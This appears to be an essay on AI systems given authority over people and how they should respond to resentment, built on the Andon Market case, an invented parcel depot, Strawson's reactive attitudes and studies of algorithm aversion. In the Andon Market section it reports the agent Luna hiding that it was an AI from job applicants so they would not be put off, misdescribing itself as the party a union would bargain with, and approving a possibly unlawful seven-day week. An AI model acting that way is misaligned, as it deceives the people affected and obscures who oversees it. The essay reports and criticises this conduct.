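# How an AI in authority over people should respond when they resent its authority

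## What it means to put an AI in charge of people

An AI supervisor is an AI system that gives directions or makes judgments that people have to follow. Companies and public bodies already use such systems to assign work, rate performance, remove contributions to websites and recommend dismissals. Many complaints about them concern errors, such as a wrong rating or an unfair shift. Another complaint is that no AI should direct people, however well it decides, and some who make this complaint are angry at having a machine over them. How the AI should respond to them depends a good deal on who gave it authority and what exactly each person objects to.

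### Andon Market

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, is an unusually well-documented case of an AI in charge of people. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave when they run real businesses, opened it in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company took a three-year lease and left an AI agent called Luna to set up a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and a connection to the internet. An AI agent is a language model that works through long tasks using tools such as email or a bank account. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. It watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. In *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post from the shop's second week, Luna listed staff schedules among the things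 it decides without human approval. Asked whether it could fire people, it answered "technically yes, but I wouldn't do it lightly".

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of the shop's staff, who have guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's assurance that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", which the company qualified with "For now".

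Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always tell them that it was an AI unless they asked. According to The Next Web, Luna explained that mentioning this in the listing would "likely deter good applicants". Luna thus assumed that some people would turn down a job because the boss was an AI, and it withheld that fact from them. Applicants who didn't know could not object before taking the job, when objecting would have been easiest.

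Luna had also written an employee handbook. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, its attendance policy called for a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. Andon Labs says the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. TechFeed reports that the company considers this typical of current agents, which it says follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted.

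One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the shop opened 68 minutes late on one that the employee worked alone. TechFeed adds that Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna approved a snack run on the company card, then reversed its decision, and the employee bought the snacks anyway. When the same employee announced another trip out, Luna told them to "STOP" because nobody else was minding the store.

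Over several months Luna issued warnings and arranged additional training, but it took no step towards dismissal until people at Andon Labs asked it to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a verbal warning. It went through the whole record only after a researcher pointed out that several formal conversations, including a written warning, had already taken place. It then recommended dismissal, with a final written warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. Humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the employee the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it, according to Pirate Wires (2026).

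Andon Labs described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee. Barmann suspects that the humans led Luna to the decision, and the sequence of events gives him some support. Whether someone is "really the right fit" is not a neutral question, and the humans prompted Luna again when the first answer was mild. However, Andon Labs later ran the same scenario three times on each of seven AI models, and TechFeed reports that four of them recommended dismissal every time, so the verdict was not a quirk of one model. But if the replays kept the human prompts, they are weak evidence of what an AI supervisor would have done if left alone. In the actual shop, Luna went no further than warnings and training for months without such prompts.

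Reports disagree about the model behind Luna at the time. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the tablet on the shop counter read "Claude Fable 5.2". The staff keep a boss with the same name while the model behind it changes, which has no real counterpart among human managers.

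The staff's views are hard to establish. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that employees called working under an algorithmic boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but gives neither names nor circumstances. A part-time worker who had been there since the opening told Pirate Wires it was "the easiest job I've ever had". He had found his dismissed colleague unreliable and was not unsettled by the dismissal. Luna's failure to make money bothered him more. Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, so neither report can be treated as a survey.

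The contented worker's account is also weaker evidence for AI management than it first appears, because he described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna answered late arrivals with "no worries" and granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result. He was at ease with authority he barely felt, so his contentment doesn't show how he would respond to an AI that enforced its own handbook.

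Andon Labs runs a second, similar business, Andon Café in Stockholm, under an agent named Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, Mona posted the listings, screened the résumés, held the phone interviews and made the offers. By mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of just over $21,000 and taken in about $5,700, according to Associated Press figures cited by The Hustle. Mona has been as indulgent as Luna, and TechFeed reports that the two agents approved all 26 leave requests they received.

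### Authority, advice, power and tools

The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* uses Mona and Luna as examples, and part of what they have is rightly called authority. One party has authority over another in some area when a standing arrangement requires the second to follow the first's directions there because of who gave them, even if she would have decided differently. Luna sets the rota, for example, so an employee scheduled for Tuesday has to come in that day even if she thinks the shop needs her more on Thursday.

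This definition is descriptive, so it doesn't settle whether the arrangement is good or whether anyone is right to go along with it. A tax office has authority in this sense over people who think the tax is unjust, and Luna has authority over the rota even if no AI should have it.

Advice leaves the decision with the person who receives it. A driver who ignores a route planner, for example, isn't disobeying anyone. A message is advice if the person who receives it can disregard it for her own reasons without having to justify that to anyone. If a company logs each time a worker departs from what the system tells her to do and asks her to justify it, the system is giving orders, even if the software calls them "suggestions".

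Power is the ability to change someone's situation whether or not she accepts it. Having authority does not guarantee having power, or the reverse. When Luna told the employee to stop, it had the authority to give the order but very little power to enforce it, since it has no body and could not block the doorway. A faulty entry system that locks a worker out of her building has power over her but no authority. People who dislike an AI's authority can sometimes ignore it, as the employee with the snacks did, but not when the AI can close their account or stop their pay. They therefore have more reason to want a say in an AI's role when it gains power along with its authority.

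The boundary that organisations blur most easily is the one between an AI in charge of people and a tool. A manager who sorts a spreadsheet by late arrivals is using a tool, because the manager still decides what the list means and the employee still answers to the manager. Research from the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) compares ClueBot, a program that polices vandalism on Wikipedia, with a spell-checker. A spell-checker helps contributors with their work, and few people would demand an appeals procedure against it because they can ignore it without consequence. ClueBot evaluated contributors' edits and sometimes overruled them. At the time of the debates over its approval, it caught about 70% of the edits that counted as vandalism, but its accuracy was not the only issue. Contributors pushed back, and the developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways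 to challenge its judgments.

Something is an authority, then, if it makes the judgment that the other person has to live with. A tool can therefore become an authority without anyone deciding that it should. If the manager with the spreadsheet approves whatever the software flags and stops reading the cases, the software has authority over her employees, even if the organisation chart still puts her in charge.

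### How much the AI decides

AI supervisors hold their authority in three grades, which differ in what a human has to do before a decision takes effect.

At the lowest grade of authority, the AI makes recommendations, which take effect only if a human adopts them. The dismissal at Andon Market belongs here, since the people at Andon Labs could have declined to act on Luna's recommendation.

At the middle grade, the AI's decisions stand by default, but a human can review and overturn them, either on request or on the human's own initiative. The program ClueBot was in roughly this position once Wikipedia's contributors had formal ways to challenge its judgments.

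At the highest grade, the AI makes and carries out decisions, normally with no human check. Luna's staff schedules come close to this. Andon Labs would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, its co-founder Lukas Petersson said, but a merely inconvenient shift does not meet that bar. Whether anyone is watching for such decisions matters more than where the bar is set. TechFeed reports that Luna once approved a seven-day working week that may have breached California labour law.

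An AI usually has different grades of authority over different kinds of decisions. Luna arranges shifts alone but only makes recommendations on dismissals. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, it said that it takes changes to policy or opening hours to a "board" at Andon Labs for approval. An employee who objects to Luna's authority may object to only some of these arrangements.

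The grade also determines what her employer can honestly tell her. If the AI only recommends, the employer can say that a person gives the orders, as long as that person really judges the case. In the Andon dismissal, the humans did much more than sign off; they started the review and corrected its first result. If the AI both makes and carries out the decisions, that reply is false, and the employer has to defend the AI's actual role. Some laws require human review of certain automated decisions, which keeps those decisions out of the highest grade.

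### Appointer, supervisor and subject

Every such arrangement has an appointer, the person or body that gave the AI supervisor its authority and can take it away. Luna's appointer is Andon Labs. An appointer can also be a government, such as Albania's, which gave an AI system the title of minister. The people under the AI's authority are its subjects, whether they are employees, pupils, benefit claimants or contributors to a website.

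The AI may owe different things to its appointer and its subjects. ("Owe" need not imply that Luna has a conscience. It can mean what Andon Labs and Anthropic ought to make the system do.) It owes the appointer the job, done within the limits of the appointment, and truthful reports on its progress. The AI's authority is only lent to it, so it cannot give that authority away. Luna could let an employee off a Tuesday shift but could not release her from its management for good, any more than a human shift manager could abolish the post of shift manager. It seems to owe Andon Labs at least a report that she objects, because the company cannot take her resentment into account if it never hears of it.

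People under the AI's authority have a claim on it for a different reason. They usually had no part in choosing it, and they live with the results. They are therefore entitled to fair decisions, to the reasons for those decisions, and to know what they are dealing with. They are also entitled not to have the AI use its position to influence them in ways the job does not require.

These duties can conflict, and at Andon Market they did so before anyone had started work. By not saying it was an AI, Luna put the appointer's interest in attracting a full field of applicants ahead of the applicants' interest in knowing who would manage them.

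People under an AI's authority also need to know who has the power to do what. Sherwood News asked Luna whom the employees would bargain with if they formed a union. Luna answered that they would bargain with Luna itself, as "the owner and operator of Andon Market". But Andon Labs owns the shop and employs the staff. An employee who believed Luna would take her complaint about having an AI manager to the AI manager, the party least able to end the arrangement. A reply in a press interview is poor evidence of how Andon Labs would treat a union, but it does show how easily an AI supervisor can take the appointer's place in conversation and obscure the appointer's role.

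Sometimes an AI's appointment involves some of the people it will have authority over. Wikipedia's editors, for example, took part in the public debates over whether to approve ClueBot. The staff of Andon Market had no say in appointing the AI in charge of them. Someone who argued against an appointment and lost is in a different position from someone who was never asked, even if both resent the same AI.

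### Two kinds of objection

People may object to an AI's decision, saying that a particular direction or judgment is wrong or unfair. They may also object to its authority, saying that an AI should not be directing them at all, even if it decides well.

To tell whether someone objects to an AI's decision or to its authority, it helps to ask whether she would be satisfied if the AI changed the decision, and whether she would accept the same decision from a human. If she objects only to the decision, such as an unfair shift, changing it would satisfy her, and she would object to it from a human too. If she objects only to the AI's authority, she would still be dissatisfied after the change, but she would accept the original shift from a human.

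The distinction matters because a good answer to one complaint can be useless for the other. If an employee believes that Luna has miscounted her late arrivals, she needs to see the records. If she believes that no machine should be keeping count of her, accurate records don't address her objection, and producing them suggests that nobody listened. Treating a complaint about a wrong rating as hostility to machines is probably worse, because it leaves the error uncorrected and insults the person who reported it.

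Real complaints seldom fall neatly into objections to an AI's decisions and objections to its authority. The Next Web reports that the day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. After a few such mornings, a worker might reasonably conclude that Luna is not fit to manage anyone. This complaint is better understood as an objection to many decisions at once, even though it concerns the whole role, because it would disappear if Luna became competent. Conversely, where the only form available is an appeal against a rating, a person who rejects the AI's role altogether will fill in that form, and her complaint will look like a dispute about the rating.

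Disobedience is also not in itself an objection of either kind. None of the reports on Andon Market records what the dismissed employee thought of having an AI for a boss. The employee may have ignored Luna over the snacks out of contempt for a machine that gives orders, or simply as some people would ignore any lax manager. Barmann leans toward the second explanation. "Nauseating" sounds more like an objection to the authority itself, but without its context it could equally describe working for someone who keeps losing the rota.

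### The parcel depot

An invented case keeps the two kinds of objection separate. A delivery company runs a parcel depot with 200 workers. At the start of each shift, and again whenever the flow of parcels changes, an AI supervisor messages each worker on a handheld scanner to assign them to unloading, sorting or loading. The company appointed the AI and can remove it. A human shift manager is on site and can change any assignment, but rarely does. The AI can record a refusal but cannot dismiss anyone.

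One afternoon the AI moves a worker from sorting to unloading. She puts the scanner down and says she will not take orders from a machine. She does not claim the move is unfair, and it isn't, because unloading is short of people and her turn has come. She did the same work without complaint when a human dispatcher assigned it. Her only objection is to the AI's authority to make the decision. The lorry is waiting, and if she does not unload it, one of the other 199 workers will have to.

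The AI could repeat the instruction and log her refusal, as a system with no provision for such cases presumably would. It also has other courses open to it:

- It can defer to her, by leaving her at sorting this once or by ceasing to direct her at all, so far as the company allows.
- It can escalate the matter, which means passing her complaint to a human who has the power to change the outcome.
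- It can point her to a standing procedure through which workers challenge its assignments, its rules or its role, and can get them changed.
- It can refer her to something meant to change her, such as a course on working with AI or a session with a counsellor.
- It can explain its reasons and try to win her over.
- It can conceal its part, for instance by sending the next instruction under the shift manager's name.

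## What resentment is, and what "because it is an AI" can mean

The depot worker who puts down her scanner has said only that she won't take orders from a machine. She may be angry with someone for putting a machine in charge of her, or she may just dislike the machine. Either reaction could have several causes.

### The will behind an act

Resentment is anger at being wronged or slighted by someone. P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from how much people care about the attitudes that others' actions show toward them. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt. But in the second case you will feel a resentment that you wouldn't feel in the first, because of what he intended and how little he cared about you.

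Resentment therefore rests on a demand that other people show us some goodwill, or at least no disregard. Strawson groups it with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings under the name "reactive attitudes". *Attitudes, Reactive* (Mason, 2013) describes these as responses to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show towards each other and themselves. Onlookers have their own version of resentment, indignation, which the worker's colleagues can feel on her behalf.

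Some acts harm people mainly through the attitude they show. Strawson's examples are insult, deliberate rudeness and "studied indifference". At the depot, the move to unloading is fair and does the worker no harm she could complain of. If anyone has wronged her, it is the company, by showing too little regard for her when it left a machine to give the order.

Resentment also treats the other party as answerable. Strawson shows this by comparing excuses with exemptions. Excuses such as "he didn't mean to" and "they left him no alternative" remove the resentment over one act, but others can still demand regard from the person. An exemption such as "he's only a child" puts the person partly or wholly outside that demand. Someone who is neither excused nor exempt can explain himself or ask for forgiveness. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness involves admitting that others could properly resent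 the attitude one showed, and giving up that attitude.

None of this makes resentment justified. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on robot errors and blame, discusses the philosopher Kate Manne's criticism that reactive attitudes, such as resentment, often track imbalances of power and keep vulnerable groups in their place. A foreman may sincerely resent taking instructions from a younger woman, but that gives her no reason to step down. The depot worker's resentment shows that she believes someone has wronged her, but somebody still has to look into whether anyone has.

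### The objective attitude

Strawson contrasts this with what he calls the objective attitude. Taking it towards someone means seeing him as a person to manage, cure or train. It leaves room for fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not for resentment or gratitude. You can talk to him and negotiate with him, but "you cannot reason with him"; at most you can pretend to.

Strawson thinks this attitude is the civilised one to take towards people whose disorder prevents ordinary relationships. He adds that we can also take it towards normal adults, to escape the strain of dealing with them, to help with policy, or out of curiosity, but not completely or for long.

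At the depot, the worker may take this attitude towards the AI, working around it as she would an unreliable conveyor belt, and then she doesn't resent it at all. The company may also take this attitude towards her. Suppose its software logs her refusal, estimates how likely she is to refuse again, and picks the message that has got similar workers moving fastest. Even if the message is gentle, the company is treating her words as data on how to handle her, and nobody has considered whether what she said is true.

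Training need not involve this attitude. Teaching a worker to use a new scanner gives her a skill she lacks. But if she can already use it and objects to taking orders from it, a course designed to end her objection treats the objection as the problem.

### Feelings that resemble resentment

A worker who resents the arrangement might say, "They think so little of us that they won't spare a person to tell us what to do." She thinks somebody has failed to show her proper regard.

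Someone with an aversion might say, "I just don't like getting orders off a screen," without accusing anyone of anything. Algorithm aversion is the narrower tendency to prefer a human's judgment even when the algorithm's is at least as good.

Distrust is a prediction, such as "It'll send me to a bay with no lorry in it." Evidence can settle that, at least in principle, but evidence about past assignments does little for a worker who is afraid and says, "Once it has learned this job, it'll have mine." People readily see a threat in robots that can criticise or replace them, according to an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Research described by the Rotman School of Management suggests that this fear can remain after other complaints are addressed. When participants expected to be evaluated and rewarded as part of a human-robot team, their workplace attitudes did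 not worsen, but they still felt nervous.

Loss of status is about rank. A worker might say, "Twelve years here, and I take my orders from the same thing that runs the conveyor." This feeling easily turns into resentment, because she only has to conclude that someone lowered her standing and didn't care. One person can have all of these feelings in a single shift.

### Whether an AI can be a fit target

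If resentment is a response to ill will or disregard, and an AI has no will, then resenting an AI looks like a mistake. Tollon (2022) gives a careful version of this argument in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*. An emotion is fitting when there is the right kind of reason to feel it toward its object. Someone whose phone fails during a purchase has reason to be frustrated, but taking revenge on the phone would be absurd. The anger in resentment is a response to poor regard, which is a failure to take other people's interests into account. Tollon argues that current AI systems cannot show poor regard because they cannot weigh interests or appreciate that they have done wrong, so they are exempt from resentment, as small children are.

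The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI cannot weigh interests, and parts of that claim have held up better than others. Tollon could say in 2022 that AI offered only technical explanations of its behaviour. A language model that runs a rota can now take account of a worker's childcare, weigh it against the shop's needs and apologise for the result. It may still have no concern for her. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that holds that a sufficiently complex AI could in principle be a moral agent, and another that holds that current systems fall short because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. The case against resenting an AI is safer if it rests on the absence of concern than on an inability to handle reasons.

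One reply is that the worker's resentment is really directed at whoever appointed the AI. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships between people and AI "layered" because a third party, the AI's provider, shapes them. The delivery company has a similar role at the depot. It chose to have a machine direct people when it could have chosen otherwise, and its managers can explain that choice. If the choice showed disregard, the company is an appropriate target for her resentment, whatever is true of machine minds. But some of this anger may be aimed at the machine itself. *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, questions whether people react only to a machine's designers and whether anger at the machine is irrational.

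Another reply is that some AI systems can be answerable in a limited way. Tollon discusses the philosopher Daniel Tigard's notion of "technological answerability", a system's capacity to recognise that someone is demanding an answer and to respond. The depot's AI has this capacity if it can tell the worker that unloading was two people short and it was her turn. It still cannot answer for the order, because it cannot compensate her for an injury or suffer any penalty that would matter to it. Tollon also worries that companies could use satisfying answers to gloss over ethical faults in their systems.

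Blaming an AI might make sense even if no AI deserves blame. *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (Altehenger and Menges, 2024) argues that blame can still serve many of its purposes when the target is a machine. Retribution is probably not one of them, because blame cannot hurt a current AI. But pedestrians can protest against a self-driving car that puts speed before their safety, even though the car will never understand them, and by protesting they show each other what they will not accept. Altehenger and Menges claim only that this gives us some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh.

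That is reason enough not to tell the depot worker "you can't resent a machine." She put the scanner down in front of her colleagues, and they understood her. The reply about the appointer seems the strongest of the replies in her case, because it needs no theory of machine minds and points to a party that can change the arrangement.

### Where people put the blame

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) tested how people divide blame when an AI's decision goes badly, in three experiments with 1,153 US participants recruited online. In the first, a technology firm's AI rejected a job applicant named Taylor. Depending on the version, the AI gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it was because she was a woman. In the second, a hospital's AI classed Taylor as a non-critical patient, and after eight hours she either received medication or died of a heart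 attack. The third added cases of kidney failure and racial discrimination. Participants rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI, its developer and its "user" deserved. The "user" was the organisation that deployed the AI, which this report calls the appointer.

An explanation by itself did not change how much participants blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame most for the developer and somewhat for the appointer, while blame for the AI hardly changed across the three experiments. A harmful outcome increased blame most for the appointer. Participants also gave the AI less responsibility than the humans for making sure decisions were correct.

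Participants' views on whether a machine can be blamed predicted how much they blamed the AI. Lima and colleagues sorted the written reasons of 993 participants. The 417 who stressed the machine's part in the decision gave it about 1.8 points more blame, other things equal, and the 174 who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. These differences are partly built in, because "the system is to blame" counted as a reason and means nearly the same thing as a high rating. Participants who stressed the machine's role also blamed the developer slightly more.

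Other experiments are less clear about whether anger reaches the people behind an AI. In one experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), based on publicised AI failures, a moral violation led participants to attribute more wrongness to the AI but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found across eight studies that sexist hiring angered people less when an algorithm did it, because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced. People were also less likely to hold the company responsible. This is compatible with Lima and colleagues' finding that people blame organisations heavily, since a company can be blamed a lot for what an algorithm does and still be blamed less than it would be for a human employee's conduct.

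Yet *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the reverse in four studies with 1,252 participants, who saw more sexist motivation in an algorithm than in a human who did the same thing. The two sets of results differ on how much ill will people see in algorithms, but in both, perceived motives shape the reaction, much as Strawson would expect.

Of these experiments, the one in *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) is closest to the depot. Robot supervisors gave people negative feedback in a laboratory. When the robot seemed more human, people saw more intention in its criticism, found it more abusive, and retaliated more by powering the robot down. An employer that gives its AI supervisor a name and a personality may therefore make the supervisor's criticism easier to resent.

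Most of these participants were judging bad decisions that affected somebody else, so the results are limited evidence about a worker who gets a fair order and still objects to its source. They do suggest that she may get angry at the scanner without blaming the company, so a company that wants to hear the complaint should tell workers plainly that it put the AI in charge.

### Five meanings of "because it is an AI"

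Suppose the worker says she won't follow the order "because it is an AI". Two questions help to show what she means. Would she still object if a human gave the same order? And would she still object if the AI always made the assignment that a fair and fully informed dispatcher would make?

| What she means | Same order from a human | Same order from a flawless AI |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot understand my case | Goes, if the human listens | Goes if she wants her circumstances counted; stays if she wants someone to understand them |
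| It makes errors | Stays, if the human errs as often | Goes |
| It cannot answer for what it does | Goes, if the human must answer for the order | Stays |
| Being placed under it is demeaning | Goes | Stays |
| It stands for an employer I distrust | Usually stays | Stays |

A worker may think the AI cannot understand her case because it doesn't know she has a bad shoulder. She then needs a way to tell it and some sign that the information changed the assignment. If she thinks instead that nothing without a body can know what four hours of unloading does to a shoulder, better data won't help, and she needs to talk to a person.

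The complaint about errors is the easiest to answer because facts are directly relevant to it. She needs to see the record of past assignments and have mistakes corrected.

If her point is that the AI cannot answer for what it does, a perfect record does not address it. She wants to know who will face her if the order injures her. The company could name a manager who answers for the AI's assignments, as long as the manager can change them and stands to lose something if they go wrong.

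The complaint that the arrangement is demeaning is about what the arrangement implies about the worker's standing. Strawson mentions the link between self-respect and the recognition of a person's dignity, which applies here. The AI's role matters more than the technology. Earp and colleagues point out that an act can be appropriate for only one party to a relationship, as when a boss gives orders to an employee. A worker may happily ask an AI to translate a form and still object when the same model tells her where to stand. Making the AI more accurate may even make things worse, by suggesting that the company thinks accuracy is all she could want from a supervisor. The company has to answer the complaint, either by changing the AI's role or by giving a reason for it that she could accept without thinking less of herself. Whether this complaint and the one about answerability are sound depends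 on what makes authority legitimate.

Finally, "a machine" may be shorthand for the people who bought it. A worker who thinks the company wants to speed up the line and cut jobs will also object to a human foreman with the same instructions. If she objects less to the foreman, it may be because she trusts him to bend a bad rule, and she misses that discretion in the AI. Otherwise, her objection has little to do with the AI. She needs commitments from the employer, such as on what the scanner records and what the company may use it for. An assurance from the AI would do little to persuade her because it comes from the party she distrusts.

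GRC Report's *When AI Chooses* describes an imagined case set in 2036. A company's board approves a cut in capacity, and its planning system picks four plants to close, eliminating 8,000 jobs. The system has not malfunctioned, and the economic case is strong. People might accept the outcome and still object that the company left this choice to an AI. Improving the system would not address that objection.

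Both tests require people to predict their own reactions, which people often do badly. Putting a human in the AI's place also brings in human motives. The findings of Bigman and colleagues suggest that a worker could suspect a human foreman of prejudice where she would not suspect a machine, so a new grievance might replace the old one. The experiments on blame used systems that had done something wrong, so they cannot show how people would react to a flawless one.

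### Why the AI should ask

The AI has her record of refusals, her scanning speed and perhaps her messages, and from these it might guess well on average which meaning applies. But the same behaviour fits all five meanings. Lima and colleagues also found that people reading about similar decisions took opposite views on whether a machine can deserve blame, so the circumstances of the order are a weak guide to what a particular worker thinks of it.

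Some wrong guesses would also suit the employer better than others. If the worker is worried about errors or needs more practice with the scanner, the employer can deal with either without changing anything important. It would be less pleased to learn that she finds the arrangement demeaning or distrusts the management. If the employer chooses how the AI interprets complaints, the AI's guesses may drift towards the explanations that suit the employer.

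Strawson's contrast gives a further reason to ask her, which would hold even if the AI's guesses were excellent. An AI that infers her meaning from her behaviour and acts on it without consulting her takes the objective attitude towards her, whereas asking treats her as someone who has reasons and can state them. Asking does this only if her answer can affect what the AI does. Otherwise the AI is doing what Strawson would call pretending to reason with her.

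Usually the AI need only ask the worker one plain question, such as "Is it this job you object to, or getting it from me?" If she objects to getting it from the AI, the AI can ask what bothers her about that. If it suggests possible reasons, it should include the employer among them. She may give two reasons, or not know. The AI should tell her who will see her answer, because a worker who distrusts the company has good reason to keep quiet if her words go into her file. She may also refuse to discuss the matter with a machine, which is consistent with her objection, and then the shift manager should ask her instead.

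## What experiments show about people under AI decision-makers

Before a company puts an AI in charge of 200 people, it can get some idea of how they will react from hundreds of experiments, though the surest way to learn what a worker objects to is to ask her. Most of the experiments study people who receive a machine's advice and may ignore it. A smaller number study people whose rating or pay depends on the machine, and these are a better guide to how the depot's workers will react.

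### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Simple statistical formulas predict many things, such as academic success or patients' health, better than human experts do. A review of 136 studies, cited in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), put the formulas' advantage at about 10% on average. People often choose the human forecaster anyway, and Dietvorst and colleagues named this tendency algorithm aversion.

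In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. For each of a set of real past applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant had gone on to do. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Before the round that counted, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they had done, some saw how the model had done on 15 applicants, some saw both, and the rest saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close enough.

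Participants who had watched the model at work were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model outperformed the humans in all five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total, but it still made mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

The 2015 finding of "algorithm aversion" is narrower than its name suggests. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model make mistakes chose it more often than they chose the human. Other researchers have nevertheless cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

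Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, which was a pound off the true weight, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, so someone who guessed 143 and then 153 had moved half the distance. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards other people's.

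The effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.42, meaning that the two groups' averages differ by 0.42 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Participants also gave more weight to an algorithm when they forecast songs' chart positions and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and they expected people to prefer the human advice.

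Algorithm appreciation, the tendency to rely more on advice from an algorithm than from a person, weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among national security professionals who make forecasts for a living, which made their forecasts less accurate. Most people give too little weight to advice from humans as well as machines because they overrate their own judgment, so someone who rejects a machine's forecast may not distrust machines in particular.

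Someone may also prefer a human without disliking machines. The depot worker didn't complain when a human dispatcher gave her the same orders, and she may miss the dispatcher more than she minds the scanner. If so, the company could help her a good deal by putting a person back on the floor, even if the AI kept assigning the work.

### When people prefer the machine

Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled these conflicting results in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis of 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer an AI to a human when they believe that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment. People did prefer the AI when they held both beliefs (effect size 0.27), and they preferred the human when either belief was missing (0.50 in the other direction).

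People tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large sets of data and to resist it in therapy, medical diagnosis and job interviews, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Co-author Jackson Lu explains that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see how they differ from everyone else. Preference for AI was also stronger in countries with low unemployment, which Lu finds unsurprising because people who worry that AI will replace them are less likely to welcome it.

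An AI supervisor usually does work of both sorts. Spreading 200 people over three areas of a depot looks impersonal, but deciding whether one of them is good enough to keep does not. On this account, the same worker could accept the AI's assignments but object to its appraisals, and more accurate appraisals would not be enough to win her over. But this doesn't fit the worker who put down her scanner, since she didn't dispute the AI's competence and the task was highly impersonal. Lu says that he and his colleagues do not claim these two factors are the only ones that matter.

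Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants, mostly in studies of consumers, and found a mild average aversion to AI (0.21). They argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their data support this. They would expect a new study's result to fall anywhere from a very strong aversion (1.20) to a strong preference for AI (0.78). Average aversion was 0.42 in studies published from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those published since 2020.

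One comparison in the same data comes close to measuring the effect of authority. Aversion averaged 0.28 towards AI with extensive autonomy and only 0.05 towards AI with limited autonomy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis covering more than 119,000 people, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) likewise conclude that both an AI's role and its capability affect whether people accept it. These results suggest that people care about how much an AI gets to decide. But they provide little evidence about how people respond when an AI makes decisions about them, since a consumer who dislikes an AI's recommendation can usually shop elsewhere.

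### Being watched and judged

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, put people in a position closer to the depot worker's. In their second experiment, 157 students worked in groups over Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. Some believed a research assistant was monitoring them, and others believed an AI was. After three minutes, every group received the same message that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park.

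When the researchers invited feedback, 31% of the students supposedly monitored by an AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those monitored by a human. The students in the AI group also produced fewer ideas, averaging about 6.1 against 8.4 (d = 0.52). One complained that the monitoring "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". The student was right, because the "AI Technology Feed" in the meeting was a Zoom account that didn't assess anyone's work.

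The comparison was not quite fair, because the research assistant had delivered the message in person while the AI's arrived as text. A third experiment, with 117 participants, used written messages for both. The gap in criticism narrowed to 12% under the AI against none under the human, and the gap in ideas to 6.2 against 7.7 (d = 0.43). Participants under the AI also felt less autonomous (d = 0.70), which statistically explained the extra criticism but not the missing ideas. The experiment therefore can't show that they held back ideas in protest, since they may have found the AI distracting.

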